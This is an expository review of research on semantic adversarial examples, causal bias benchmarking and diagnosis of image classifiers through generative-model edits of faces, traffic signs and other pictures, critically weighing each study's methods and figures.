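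With AttGAN and five attributes, ten random guesses fooled the classifier on 67.2% of faces, while the search fooled it on only 29.6%. The search therefore missed many failures, so even the optimised results don't show how many faces have one. Failures were also far more common among these random edits, at roughly one in ten if all faces were equally vulnerable. This may be because both sets of attributes include a moustache, which can change the gender that people perceive.

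### Why more attributes make the search stronger

Joshi and colleagues attribute the success of the three-attribute edits to the size of the search space, and they analyse a simplified case to support this. Pictures are lists of $d$ numbers that scatter, with standard deviation $\sigma$, around one of two centres, $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$. The classifier is linear. It multiplies the numbers by weights $\hat{w}$, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the sum. An edit adds a combination of $k$ fixed patterns to the picture, where $k$ stands for the number of attributes, and may change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The proportion $\beta$ of pictures for which some permitted edit causes an error then satisfies

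$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle \hat{w}, \theta^\star\rangle - k\,c\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The term $\langle \hat{w}, \theta^\star\rangle$ is the classifier's margin, its score for a typical picture. The constant $c$ combines a measure of the patterns' size with the classifier's strongest response to any of them. Each attribute can reduce the margin by up to $c\varepsilon$, and the bound holds as long as the margin stays positive after these reductions.

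For example, suppose the margin is 3, $\sigma = 1$ and $c\varepsilon = 0.25$. With one attribute, the remaining margin is 2.75, and editing can make at most 2.3% of pictures fail. The limit rises to 13.5% with four attributes and 61% with eight. With twelve, no margin remains and the limit is 100%. A comparable bound for pixel attacks depends on the number of pixels instead of the number of attributes, $k$, which is consistent with how hard such attacks are to resist.

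These bounds can't demonstrate that semantic adversarial examples exist, although the paper's abstract says they do, because an upper limit on errors is compatible with no errors at all. The analysis also assumes edits that add fixed patterns, whereas a decoder redraws the whole face in a way that depends on the photograph. Joshi's team calls the analysis "stylized and not directly applicable to deep neural classifiers". In a simulation with noisy 10-by-10-pixel digits and a small neural network, accuracy did fall as the number of dimensions grew, but making the edits nonlinear, and so more like those of a real decoder, weakened the attack. The team found this surprising and didn't explain it.

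### Whether the faces kept their perceived gender

Joshi and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendix, checking whether people would still give the edited faces their original gender labels. They measured accuracy against the labels of the unedited photographs, so every face whose perceived gender changed counted as an error.

Adding glasses is unlikely to change the correct label. Moustaches, eyebrows and perhaps nose shape are more doubtful, and adding eyebrows to the five AttGAN attributes coincided with a fall in accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4%. The controls may also change more than their names suggest. Joshi's team says attributes are often difficult to decouple and calls this a key obstacle. It made their multi-attribute Fader Networks hard to train, so they also tried connecting three single-attribute networks in sequence. Each network reconstructed the image again,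 which made the results blurrier. If the control for nose shape also changed the jaw or the makeup, some of the 86% of "failures" may be correct answers about altered faces. A search makes this problem worse because it favours any edit that changes the classifier's output, including one that changes the correct label.

A year earlier, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had paid people to check labels in a similar search. They trained a GAN that takes a label as input, kept the label fixed, and searched the space of random codes for pictures that a classifier got wrong. They tested digits, and perceived gender on CelebA. They defined a failure as a picture on which the classifier disagrees with a human judge. Five workers each labelled the picture or rejected it as illegitimate, and the majority decided. On real images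 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified pictures per digit for each of two classifiers with certified protection against small pixel changes. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, but in only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures meant to show a 1. Without this check, the team would have wrongly counted about half of those pictures as failures. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for Joshi's edited faces.

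Zhao and colleagues had relied on distance instead. They found the latent code of an image, sampled codes at growing distances from it, and kept the nearest one whose picture changed the classifier's output. They acknowledge that this implicitly assumes a small enough change to the code leaves the image in the same class. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged that 88% of the pictures that fooled a weak classifier looked handwritten, as did 71% of those that fooled a stronger one. The questions were about how natural the pictures looked and how similar they were to the original, so the answers don't establish which digit people saw.

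To change the classifier's output from "church" to "tower" in the team's photographs, the search narrowed buildings, sharpened roofs and, in one case, turned a tree into a tower. The team considers these changes natural for such scenes, and they may well be, but a picture that has gained a tower is a poor test of whether the classifier wrongly detects one. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* uses the same kind of search to explain a classifier, and there such a change is the desired result, as when a 4 gradually becomes a 9.

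### Whether the search stays among natural pictures

An attribute model can produce unnatural pictures. Joshi's team let the attribute values of the Fader Networks range from $-3$ to 3, although the training labels were only 0 and 1. These limits were meant to keep the pictures valid, but some of the team's single-attribute edits still had severe artifacts. The classifier labelled these distorted faces correctly.

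A search over one attribute can change the picture in only one way, which the decoder determines. If that change doesn't affect what the classifier relies on, the face can become badly distorted while the classifier's output stays the same. A pixel attack can instead alter the pixels that matter most to the classifier. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that requiring images to be natural may protect classifiers. But the distorted faces came from the same kind of model and the same permitted range as the faces that fooled the classifier, so the fact that the model produced a failing picture is no evidence that the picture looks natural.

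Their comparison with pixel attacks is also hard to interpret. To make it fair, they let the pixel attacks change each pixel by up to 1.74, the largest change that their best multi-attribute edits had made. Pixel values run from $-1$ to 1, so this is 87% of the full range, and a pixel of medium brightness could take any value. Stutz and colleagues allowed 30% of the range, which is already a visible change. Under the limit of 1.74, accuracy fell to 0% with the strongest pixel attack, 26.2% with an attack that takes repeated small steps, and 91.6% with an attack that takes a single step. An attacker who may repaint nearly the whole face should always succeed, so the last two results probably reflect how the attacks were set up. The comparison doesn't establish that attribute edits are stronger than pixel disturbances of the usual, hardly visible size. The 1.74 figure describes only the most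 altered pixel, which might lie on a dark glasses frame, so it doesn't mean that the edited faces changed beyond recognition.

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested how often changing attribute values alone succeeds at a harder task, which is to make a face verification system accept one person as a specific other person chosen in advance. Such a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Varying a single attribute between its old and new values succeeded in 0.08% of cases against one system and at most 0.31% against three others. The team then mixed the editing network's internal feature maps for the two versions of the face, with a separate weight for every number in the map, and succeeded in 99.4% to 100% of cases against the first system.

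These results don't contradict the 52% for glasses, since it is much easier to switch a face from one of two labels to the other than to make it match a particular stranger. They do indicate that the later success came from giving each number its own weight. This lets the search combine parts of both versions into a face that no setting of the attribute would produce, so the argument from natural variation no longer applies. In a study, 77 participants selected these pictures as reasonable-looking in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for pictures from a pixel attack and the 50% expected from guessing. Qiu and colleagues criticise Joshi's pictures as blurry, with many noticeable artifacts, and suspect that a search over so few values has too little freedom to do better.

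### Traffic signs and a planted fault

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) still use this approach in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*. They apply it to German traffic signs with a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder takes a class label as well as a latent code. The label is one of 43 sign classes, and the code has 16 numbers that represent everything else, such as brightness, blur and size. The program draws a random code and changes it in 20 steps to increase the classifier's loss, but no number may move by more than 0.5. The class stays fixed and serves as the expected answer. Because the 16 numbers are unlabelled, the search doesn't target chosen attributes.

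The team generated 2,000 tests per class, 86,000 in total, in about seven minutes. The first classifier failed on 76% of them, compared with 8% of tests made from random codes without a search. A better classifier failed on 44% and 2%, respectively. Failure rates by class ranged from 99.9% for "bicycles crossing" to 2.6% for "no entry", whose colour and shape stand out.

The first classifier misclassified 10.9% of real test photographs, and the better one misclassified 1.1%. The failure rates in the random tests were fairly close to these, at 7.8% and 1.7%, while those in the searched tests were far higher. Two classifiers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with the results on faces. A search can show that failures exist, but it greatly overstates how often they occur. The failure rate also depends on how far the codes lie from the centre of the latent space. When the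 team doubled the range of the random codes, the failure rate without a search rose from 8% to 33%. They note that distant codes can decode into unrealistic images.

Speth and colleagues, unlike the earlier studies, tested whether the search would find a fault they had planted. They gave wrong labels to training photographs with bright surroundings and trained a classifier on them. For one sign, with 30% of the classifier's training photographs mislabelled, about 1,200 of 2,000 tests from the search had bright surroundings, compared with about 1,000 of 2,000 random tests. With 10% mislabelled, grouping the failing tests by their codes produced a cluster of 385 centred 0.41 from the planted fault. For the classifier without the planted fault, no cluster was closer than 1.09.

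This is direct evidence that a latent search can lead to a weakness that real photographs would also trigger, because bright surroundings occur in the photographs themselves. But it is a favourable case, because the team chose a fault they knew the autoencoder could represent, and they acknowledge that the method can't find any other kind. They also had to drop CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, because the decoder's pictures were all blurred. They don't report checking whether people would still read each generated traffic sign as the class given to the decoder.

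## The case for edits as controlled experiments

If a search fools a gender classifier by changing glasses, age and smile together, the result doesn't show which of the three caused the failure. Researchers who treat edits as controlled experiments change attributes according to a plan fixed in advance, rather than searching for settings that fool the classifier, and then compare the results. To test the effect of hair length, for example, they need two sets of faces that are alike in everything else that affects the classifier. They don't have to show that the edited faces could occur in real photographs.

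*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) makes the main argument for this approach. It starts from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used PPB to test commercial gender classifiers and found far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. The portraits are balanced by gender and skin colour, but very few of the men have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair.

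Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 70% of the dark-skinned women in the test set have short hair, but only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rate will be 7.6% for dark-skinned women and 2.8% for light-skinned women, even though skin tone has no effect on the classifier.

### Comparing scores before and after an edit

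Denton and colleagues had already tried a simple version of the experiment in 2019, with their smile classifier. If $G$ is the generator, $f$ the classifier's score from 0 to 1, and $d$ the latent direction for an attribute such as makeup, the score sensitivity is the average over many random codes $z$ of

$$f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))$$

This measure doesn't require a correct label for either picture. Increases and decreases in the score can cancel out in the average, so the team also counted how often the output flipped in each direction. The scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and they changed most on faces where the classifier was already uncertain (scores between 0.3 and 0.7). Some outputs flipped even though the mouth looked nearly the same.

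Denton's team fitted each of the other latent directions on images in which smiling was equally common with and without the attribute, so that edits along those directions wouldn't also change the smile. They checked the images themselves to confirm that the expression stayed constant. They also defined a measure of how much other people would see a second attribute change, such as hair during a makeup edit, but left collecting those judgments to future work. Without those judgments, we can't tell how much of the classifier's measured sensitivity to a makeup edit is due to makeup and how much is due to hair.

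### Fitting directions to what people see

Balakrishnan's team used StyleGAN2 to generate faces from random codes, so the pictures show no real people. "Gender" and "age" in their study mean what a casual observer perceives. The team collected observers' judgments twice, first to find the latent directions and again to measure these attributes in the finished pictures.

Mechanical Turk workers rated 5,000 generated faces for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smile, hair length and how fake the image looked, with five workers rating each property. A trained classifier could have labelled the faces more cheaply, but if it treated short hair as a sign of masculinity, the latent directions fitted to its labels would also mix hair length with gender.

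For each attribute $j$, the team then fitted a linear model that predicts the ratings from the latent code:

$$s_j(z) = \langle n_j, z \rangle + b_j$$

The codes with a score of zero form a hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions) that marks the attribute's boundary or neutral value, for instance between short and long hair. As in Denton's study, the latent direction is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, here the normal $n_j$. To make a set of matched faces, the program moves a random code to a point where every attribute to be varied has a score of zero, then takes steps of fixed size from there.

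### Correcting a direction

The normals for two attributes are usually not perpendicular, so moving along one also changes the other score. Suppose the latent code has only two numbers, and the normals for hair length and gender are

$$n_h = (1,\,0), \qquad n_g = (0.6,\,0.8)$$

where a higher gender score means a more feminine face. A step of length 1 along $n_h$ raises the hair score by 1, but it also raises the gender score by 0.6. The faces with longer hair would look more feminine too, and a tester couldn't tell which change affected the classifier.

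The correction, called orthogonalisation, subtracts from $n_h$ the part that lies along $n_g$:

$$v_h = n_h - \langle n_h, n_g \rangle\, n_g = (1,\,0) - 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.64,\,-0.48)$$

Moving the code by $v_h$ changes the gender score by $0.6 \times 0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.48 = 0$ and the hair score by 0.64. To raise the hair score by a full point, the program divides $v_h$ by 0.64 and moves the code by $(1,\,-0.75)$. This move has length 1.25, which is 25% longer than the uncorrected move. If the two normals overlapped by 0.9 instead of 0.6, the move would be 2.3 times as long as the uncorrected one, with a greater risk of reaching codes that decode badly. With more attributes, the program subtracts everything that $n_h$ shares with any of the other normals.

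In the team's example pictures, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, and the correction removed this effect. The correction made little difference to skin colour edits, whose direction was already almost perpendicular to the others.

The correction keeps only the linear scores constant, so a face can still change in ways the linear model doesn't predict or in attributes nobody rated.

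### From faces to effects

The team made 1,000 grids of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Workers rated all 8,000 pictures on the same eight properties. Including the ratings of the first 5,000 faces, the team collected 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. It paid workers 1.2 cents per rating, or about $6,240 in total.

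The correct labels came from people's ratings rather than the generator's settings, so a face generated as female was labeled male if people saw a man. The team removed pictures that workers rated on average as likely fake or worse, and those with ambiguous gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,713. For the comparison with PPB, which contains only adults, they also removed children and teenagers, which left 5,335. Removing pictures made the labels more reliable but left some sets of matched faces incomplete. The 2,287 pictures removed in the first step came from at least 286 different grids, so many of the remaining faces had lost some of their counterparts. The analysis therefore compares groups of faces rather than versions of the same face.

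The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect. For dark skin, it is the average change in the classifier's error if every face changed from light to dark skin and all else stayed the same. In a perfectly controlled experiment, it could be estimated by subtracting one error rate from another:

$$\text{effect of attribute } j = E_j^1 - E_j^0$$

where $E_j^1$ is the error rate on faces with the attribute and $E_j^0$ the rate on faces without it. The grids were not perfectly controlled. Lengthening a man's hair, for example, often gave him a beard as well. Because workers had rated facial hair, the team could adjust for it with a regression:

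$$e^i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j^i + \epsilon^i$$

Here $e^i$ is the classifier's error on picture $i$, $x_j^i$ is 1 if people saw attribute $j$ in it and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon^i$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates the effect of attribute $j$ with the other listed attributes held constant. In the invented example, the regression would assign 8 percentage points to short hair and none to dark skin. This interpretation is correct under three conditions:

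1. A linear model fits the relationship between attributes and errors reasonably well.
2. The model includes every attribute that matters, so there is no hidden cause.
3. The model leaves out attributes that $x_j$ itself influences, since these would absorb part of its effect.

The third condition is hard to meet for gender. The regression includes makeup and beards, and both remained unevenly distributed between the male and female faces. If making a face female also adds makeup, the makeup coefficient absorbs some of the effect of the gender edit.

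The team used logistic regression for the final analysis, which suits an outcome between 0 and 1. Each coefficient is a change in the log odds of an error, so a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

### Hair length instead of skin tone

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a photo collection chosen to be more balanced by race, gender and age. On their own copy of PPB, both did significantly worse on dark-skinned women than on the other groups, as the commercial systems had.

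On the grids, however, changing skin tone had no consistent effect on errors. Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones. In the regression, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible. Error rates on the generated faces were similar to those on PPB or higher, so the faces weren't too easy.

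The two results suggest different repairs. An engineer who relied on PPB might add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training set. The grids suggest adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, as well as children and teenagers. (Among the faces left out of the comparison with PPB, the CelebA classifier often mistook baby boys for girls.)

The evidence that skin tone has no effect is weaker than the evidence that hair length has one. After the workers had finished rating, the team noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier that uses earrings as a cue for women would do unusually well on those faces, which could hide a real disadvantage from dark skin. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. The team acknowledges this problem and also suggests that the added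 beards may explain why long hair caused no extra errors on men.

They also claim that such an experiment measures a property of the algorithm, so its results hold for any population. That is true only if an attribute has the same effect on everyone. Hair length affected errors on women but hardly on men, so its average effect depends on what share of the faces are female.

The result also does not extend to other kinds of classifier. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes a similar experiment with a CelebA classifier that rates faces as attractive or not. In that experiment, pale skin did more than any other attribute to make the classifier output "attractive".

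### Why the unequal error rates remain

In the invented example, the classifier still misclassifies 7.6% of the dark-skinned women in the test set after we learn that short hair is the cause. If a hairstyle that causes errors is more common in one group, the classifier makes more errors on that group, and testing it on real photographs is the direct way to find this out. Balakrishnan's team accepts that such tests give useful information about unequal outcomes in the population they sample. The team used the grids to test something else, whether an error rate would change if only skin tone changed. They never ran the commercial systems on the grids, so the experiment doesn't show what caused those systems' errors.

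Knowing the cause of a classifier's errors matters most when trying to fix them. Teru and Chakraborty (2019), in *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification*, used a Fader Network to remove race from the latent code and trained a gender classifier on what was left. The gap between the best and worst of five racial groups narrowed from 8.3 to 6.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell for every group, and overall accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.8%. They couldn't guarantee that the training had removed only race. If hairstyle or another attribute causes the errors, removing race may discard useful information without correcting the cause.

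### Face recognition

Testing face recognition requires knowing whether two pictures show the same person, and for generated faces there is no true answer. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, let human observers decide. They used each of 100 starting codes to make six faces (male and female versions of a White, a Black and an East Asian face), then varied pose, lighting, age and expression. They combined the resulting 10,200 faces into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people. Nine people judged each pair. The team dropped the two highest and two lowest answers, averaged the other five, and applied a cut-off to the average to set the correct label. Including ratings of single faces, the team collected 555,000 judgments.

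All three recognition models in the study made the fewest errors on White faces. When the two pictures being compared differed in age, all three did worst on Black men. When they differed in pose, one model did significantly worse on Black women. When they differed in lighting, error rates were mostly similar across groups.

This doesn't contradict the result for gender classifiers, because the task is different and the edit from a White to a Black face changes facial features as well as skin tone. Unlike the earlier study, this one derived its race and gender directions from a classifier's labels for 100,000 generated faces, which is a weakness.

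A poor generator could produce the same pattern by making different Black faces too much alike, so that a recognition system confused them more often. Human observers' judgements showed no statistical difference between the groups in how alike the paired faces looked, which counts against this explanation. But people generally recognise faces from their own group better than those from other groups, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their observers came from different parts of the world.

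### Vision-language models

A vision-language model processes pictures and text together, so a tester can measure its response to a face without having it assign a label. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested CLIP on 18,000 faces generated by the method of Liang's team. They measured how closely each face matched phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person" and subtracted its match with a neutral phrase. Smiling changed the results more than age did, and the effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly. A comparison of age groups that doesn't control for smiling can therefore mistake an effect of smiling for an effect of age.

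Of all the groups, CLIP matched Black women with the least smiling expressions to descriptions of competence least closely, and those with the broadest smiles most closely. Their scores also varied with age in an unusual pattern that was not evident in two large collections of real photographs. This is the reverse of the PPB case, where the experiment failed to confirm a difference seen in real portraits. Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled expressions and lighting hide the age pattern in real photographs. The pattern could instead be specific to the generated faces, which differ slightly in brightness between groups, although CLIP's responses to them resembled its responses to real photographs on six summary measures.

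Newer audits edit real photographs instead. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. The researchers used an image model from Google to change only the face in each photograph, making one version for every combination of five racial groups and two genders. They then tested five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the resulting 480 pictures.

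In one task, the models saw two versions of the same photograph and chose which person appeared to earn more, or which one the user would feel more comfortable approaching. They favoured men on the first question and women on the second. In another task, the models recommended a salary based on an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. The biographies were the same for every face, so any systematic difference in salary had to come from the picture. Changing the face changed the recommended salaries, most strongly for chief executives, but the size and direction of the gaps varied with the model and the occupation.

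Chen's team also compared Gemini's answers on the edited pictures with its answers on VisBias, an earlier set of uncontrolled photographs. They measured how far the salary answers about each group departed from the overall distribution. The figure fell from 7.5 on the uncontrolled photographs to 4.2 on the edited ones for women, and from 11.7 to 4.7 for men. This is consistent with clothing and background accounting for part of the differences seen in ordinary photographs. But the two sets contain different photographs, and not every figure fell. For education answers about Black people, it rose from 2.5 to 4.9.

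Generating new faces from prompts gives much less control than editing one photograph. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that one gender classifier correctly labeled 84.8% of generated images of "happy" women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. The images weren't matched, so the two groups may differ in much more than expression, and the drop can't be attributed to expression alone.

Even edits of real photographs need to be measured. Chen and colleagues confirmed that 97.9% of their pictures showed the intended race and gender, and their main findings held up when they checked for side effects such as changed expressions. They still advise against reading the results as strictly causal, because an edit may also alter perceived age or hair. Such side effects are a particular problem when they differ between the groups being compared. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026),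 an audit of three image editors, found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of outputs, and unrequested changes of apparent race that mostly affected people who weren't White. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), which covers 40 attributes, found that hair edits caused the largest demographic differences in unrequested changes for almost every editor. Repeating the hair experiment with one of these editors would still require people to rate the edited pictures.

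## The case for edits that diagnose or certify a classifier

Engineers who can retrain a classifier want to know which attributes it depends on, so that they can correct its training data, or to have a proof that it tolerates a whole range of head poses or expressions. A single misclassified face is of little use to them. Researchers who take this third view use edited images to measure how much the classifier depends on each attribute, though they may not need to generate images for a proof.

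In the controlled experiments, testers chose the attributes in advance, so they couldn't measure the effect of one they hadn't listed, such as earrings. Diagnostic methods try to find such attributes automatically.

### Style channels

Most of these methods edit images with StyleGAN2. Its generator first converts a random code into an intermediate code of 512 numbers. Each layer then uses this code to compute one setting, called a style channel, for each of its feature maps (grids of numbers that gradually turn into the picture). Each style channel controls how strongly its feature map affects the result.

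A generator for pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style channels. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) generated 1,000 faces and computed which pixels each channel affects most. Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps inside the network, 1,871 consistently affected one region, most often clothes or hair. The 3,040 channels that control the conversion to colours all affected the whole picture. Separate channels changed whether an ear was visible, its shape, and whether it had an earring.

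Changing one number in the intermediate code alters many channels and usually several attributes. Individual channels are more selective, scoring 0.75 against the intermediate code's 0.54 on a scale where 1 means that each number captures only one attribute. But the channels have no names, so diagnosing a classifier requires finding the ones that influence it and working out what they show.

### From chosen attributes to discovered ones

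The simplest solution is to let a person name the attributes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, ask the user for words such as "bangs" or "lipstick". CLIP converts "a face with bangs" and "a face" into two vectors, and a matrix prepared in advance translates the difference between them into changes to the style channels. A program then searches for the amount of change that most affects the classifier, with penalties for altering the picture's overall structure or the label that CLIP assigns to it. The sensitivity score for attribute $i$ is the average change in the classifier's output,

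$$h_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\big|$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the picture that the search produces from $x$ by changing only that attribute.

To test these scores, Luo's team trained classifiers with deliberate faults. They trained one age classifier on 20,200 CelebA photographs in which nearly all the young people had bangs and nearly all the others had none. Bangs received the highest score with both StyleGAN2 and AttGAN, but the other attributes scored lower with AttGAN. The team attributes this to AttGAN's better separation of attributes. If that is right, part of the sensitivity measured with StyleGAN2 comes from unintended changes. The team also asked 34 people whether the edited pictures kept their correct labels. Between 88% and 94% of the answers were yes, depending on the group of participants and the kind of picture.

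The user can still leave out the attribute that matters. *Explaining in Style* (2021) had already described StylEx, a system that doesn't need a list of attributes. For each classifier, it trains a new StyleGAN2 and an encoder, which together form an autoencoder. One term in the loss penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for a photograph and for its reconstruction. Without this term, a generator trained on pictures of the retina might never learn to draw the small signs of disease that a medical classifier depends on.

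A second program raises and lowers each style channel on many images and selects the channel with the largest average effect on the classifier. It sets aside the images on which this channel had a large effect, then repeats the search on the rest. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it found channels that controlled open mouths, eye shape, and pointed or dropped ears. People still had to look at the pictures and name the attributes.

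Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, automated the naming as well. Their program learns a few edits that each flip the classifier's output on many images. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, supplies candidate names, and CLIP selects those that best match how each edit changed the pictures. A penalty again keeps CLIP's label for the picture constant. When the team removed that penalty while testing a gender classifier, the search simply changed the person's perceived gender.

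Wang's team planted a fault in each of three classifiers. The program ranked the planted attribute first for the gender classifier (smiling) and the glasses classifier (lipstick). For the age classifier, it ranked the planted attribute, bangs, second to brown hair. The team found that 85.8% of the brown-haired people in CelebA are labeled "young", so the program may have detected a real dependence that nobody had planted.

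These tests show that the methods can find strong faults involving attributes that CLIP recognises. Both teams assume that CLIP is good enough for the task, and an attribute it can't recognise would get a wrong name or a misleading score.

The results also need interpretation, because a list of influential attributes doesn't show which are good evidence and which are misleading shortcuts. For example, both methods found that a classifier of cats and dogs was sensitive to vertical pupils. Cats have vertical pupils and dogs don't, so they are good evidence for telling the two apart.

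### Relevant and spurious features

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, make this distinction part of the test. Their tool, DETECT, works with features, properties of the picture that a style channel controls. They call a feature task-relevant if changing it alone can change the correct label, and irrelevant if it never does. An irrelevant feature is spurious if there is a pair of pictures $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that feature and for which

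$$\big|F_t(x') - F_t(x)\big| > \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.4\,\big|F_t(x)\big|$$

Here $F_t$ is the classifier's logit for the label $t$, its raw score before conversion to a probability.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier outputs "glasses" when its logit is positive. It gives an image of a woman with glasses a logit of 5 (a probability of 99.3%), so $\tau$ is 2. Raising her eyebrows lowers the logit to 2.6. The classifier still outputs "glasses", with a probability of 93.1%, but DETECT records a failure because the logit has changed by 2.4, which is more than $\tau$. Removing the glasses changes the logit much more, to $-3$, but the classifier should respond to that edit.

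The threshold depends on the classifier's initial confidence. For a face with a logit of 0.5, a fall to 0.25 is enough, although the probability drops only from 62% to 56%. A spurious feature in this sense is therefore evidence that the classifier's confidence depends on something irrelevant, but it may never cause a wrong label.

### How DETECT tests a classifier

DETECT starts from generated faces rather than photographs and proceeds in five steps.

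1. It generates a picture from a random code and records the classifier's logit.
2. It computes how strongly each style channel would affect the logit, by tracing the logit back through the classifier and the generator. It keeps the 15 most influential channels in each early or middle layer and the top 5 in each of the last layers.
3. It changes one of these channels at a time, by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. If the logit falls by more than 40%, the channel counts as influential.
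4. It shows a vision-language model the original picture, the changed picture and a map of the differences, and asks whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. A majority vote over several pictures decides whether the channel is relevant.
5. It applies a different criterion to each kind of channel. If an irrelevant channel was influential, the classifier has failed. For a relevant channel, DETECT searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's output, and the vision-language model gives the resulting picture a new label.

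In the last step, if changing a relevant channel flips the classifier's prediction, the classifier isn't necessarily wrong, because the edit may have actually removed the glasses. The new label replaces the usual assumption that the original label still holds.

For the second step, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of ranking channels on 50 random faces. The best method averages the result over ten slightly altered copies of the code. It took 5.8 seconds per face, and the channels it selected lowered the logit by 0.58 on average. A method that doesn't need access to the classifier's internals tried all 9,088 channels in turn. This took 140 seconds, and the channels it selected lowered the logit by only 0.06.

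### Results on faces, cars and dogs

The team tested classifiers for glasses and for perceived gender on faces, a car detector, and a classifier of 78 dog breeds. Their baseline was Mimicry, an earlier test generator that mixes the intermediate codes of pictures from different classes until the classifier is close to changing its output. The table compares Mimicry with a simplified version of DETECT that omits the question about relevance.

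| Task | Method | Time (s) | Change in pixels | Structural similarity | Distance from a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | DETECT | 1.3 | 0.088 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Glasses | Mimicry | 96.8 | 0.250 | 0.42 | 3.00 |
| Gender | DETECT | 3.8 | 0.115 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gender | Mimicry | 96.3 | 0.247 | 0.42 | 1.87 |
| Cars | DETECT | 3.2 | 0.094 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Cars | Mimicry | 51.0 | 0.251 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
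| Dogs | DETECT | 3.7 | 0.073 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Dogs | Mimicry | 12.3 | 0.281 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

DETECT changed the pictures much less, as one would expect from a tool that alters one channel instead of mixing whole codes. It came closer to the point where the output flips for glasses and gender, but not for cars, and the two methods were about equal for dogs. The full version did worse than Mimicry on gender, with a distance of 2.44. Chen's team suggests that a broad attribute such as gender requires more than a few relevant channels. (The times seem to exclude the ranking of channels, which took longer than 1.3 seconds by itself.)

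A separate experiment compared two classifiers that detect glasses almost equally well. ResNet50, trained in full on CelebA, was correct on 99.7% of test photographs. SWAG, a transformer in which only a small final part was trained for the task, was correct on 99.2%. Of the edits that strongly affected ResNet50, 329 of 415 changed the glasses themselves, compared with 55 of 168 for SWAG. ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height, clothing and frame style, while SWAG responded more to lighting, exposure and face width.

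This evidence suggests that two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can depend on different things, and that a test set of photographs wouldn't reveal it. But the numbers are less reliable than they look, because they leave out every channel that influenced only one picture. This removes 24% of the influential edits for ResNet50 and 68% for SWAG. The channel counts are also inconsistent. For SWAG, the team lists 60 channels, of which 39 are relevant and 56 spurious, so at least 35 must have counted as both, even though a majority vote should have assigned each channel to one group.

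Chen's team also tried SpRAy, an older method that marks the pixels a classifier relies on and groups similar patterns. It repeatedly marked the area around the glasses, so the classifier could be using the frames or the eyebrows just above them. DETECT can change the eyebrows separately. However, unlike Luo's and Wang's teams, Chen's team didn't plant a known fault, so there is no independent confirmation that the features DETECT found are the ones the classifier uses.

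### Letting another model judge relevance

DETECT's verdict depends on the vision-language model's answer. If an edit removes the glasses and the model overlooks this, DETECT records a failure for a classifier that correctly changed its output. If the model wrongly reports that the glasses changed, the stricter criterion misses a real dependence on eyebrows.

Chen's team checked several models against 1,069 answers from 69 people. The models agreed with people less on relevance than on the simpler question of whether a picture shows glasses. The team chose a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, as the best compromise between agreement and cost.

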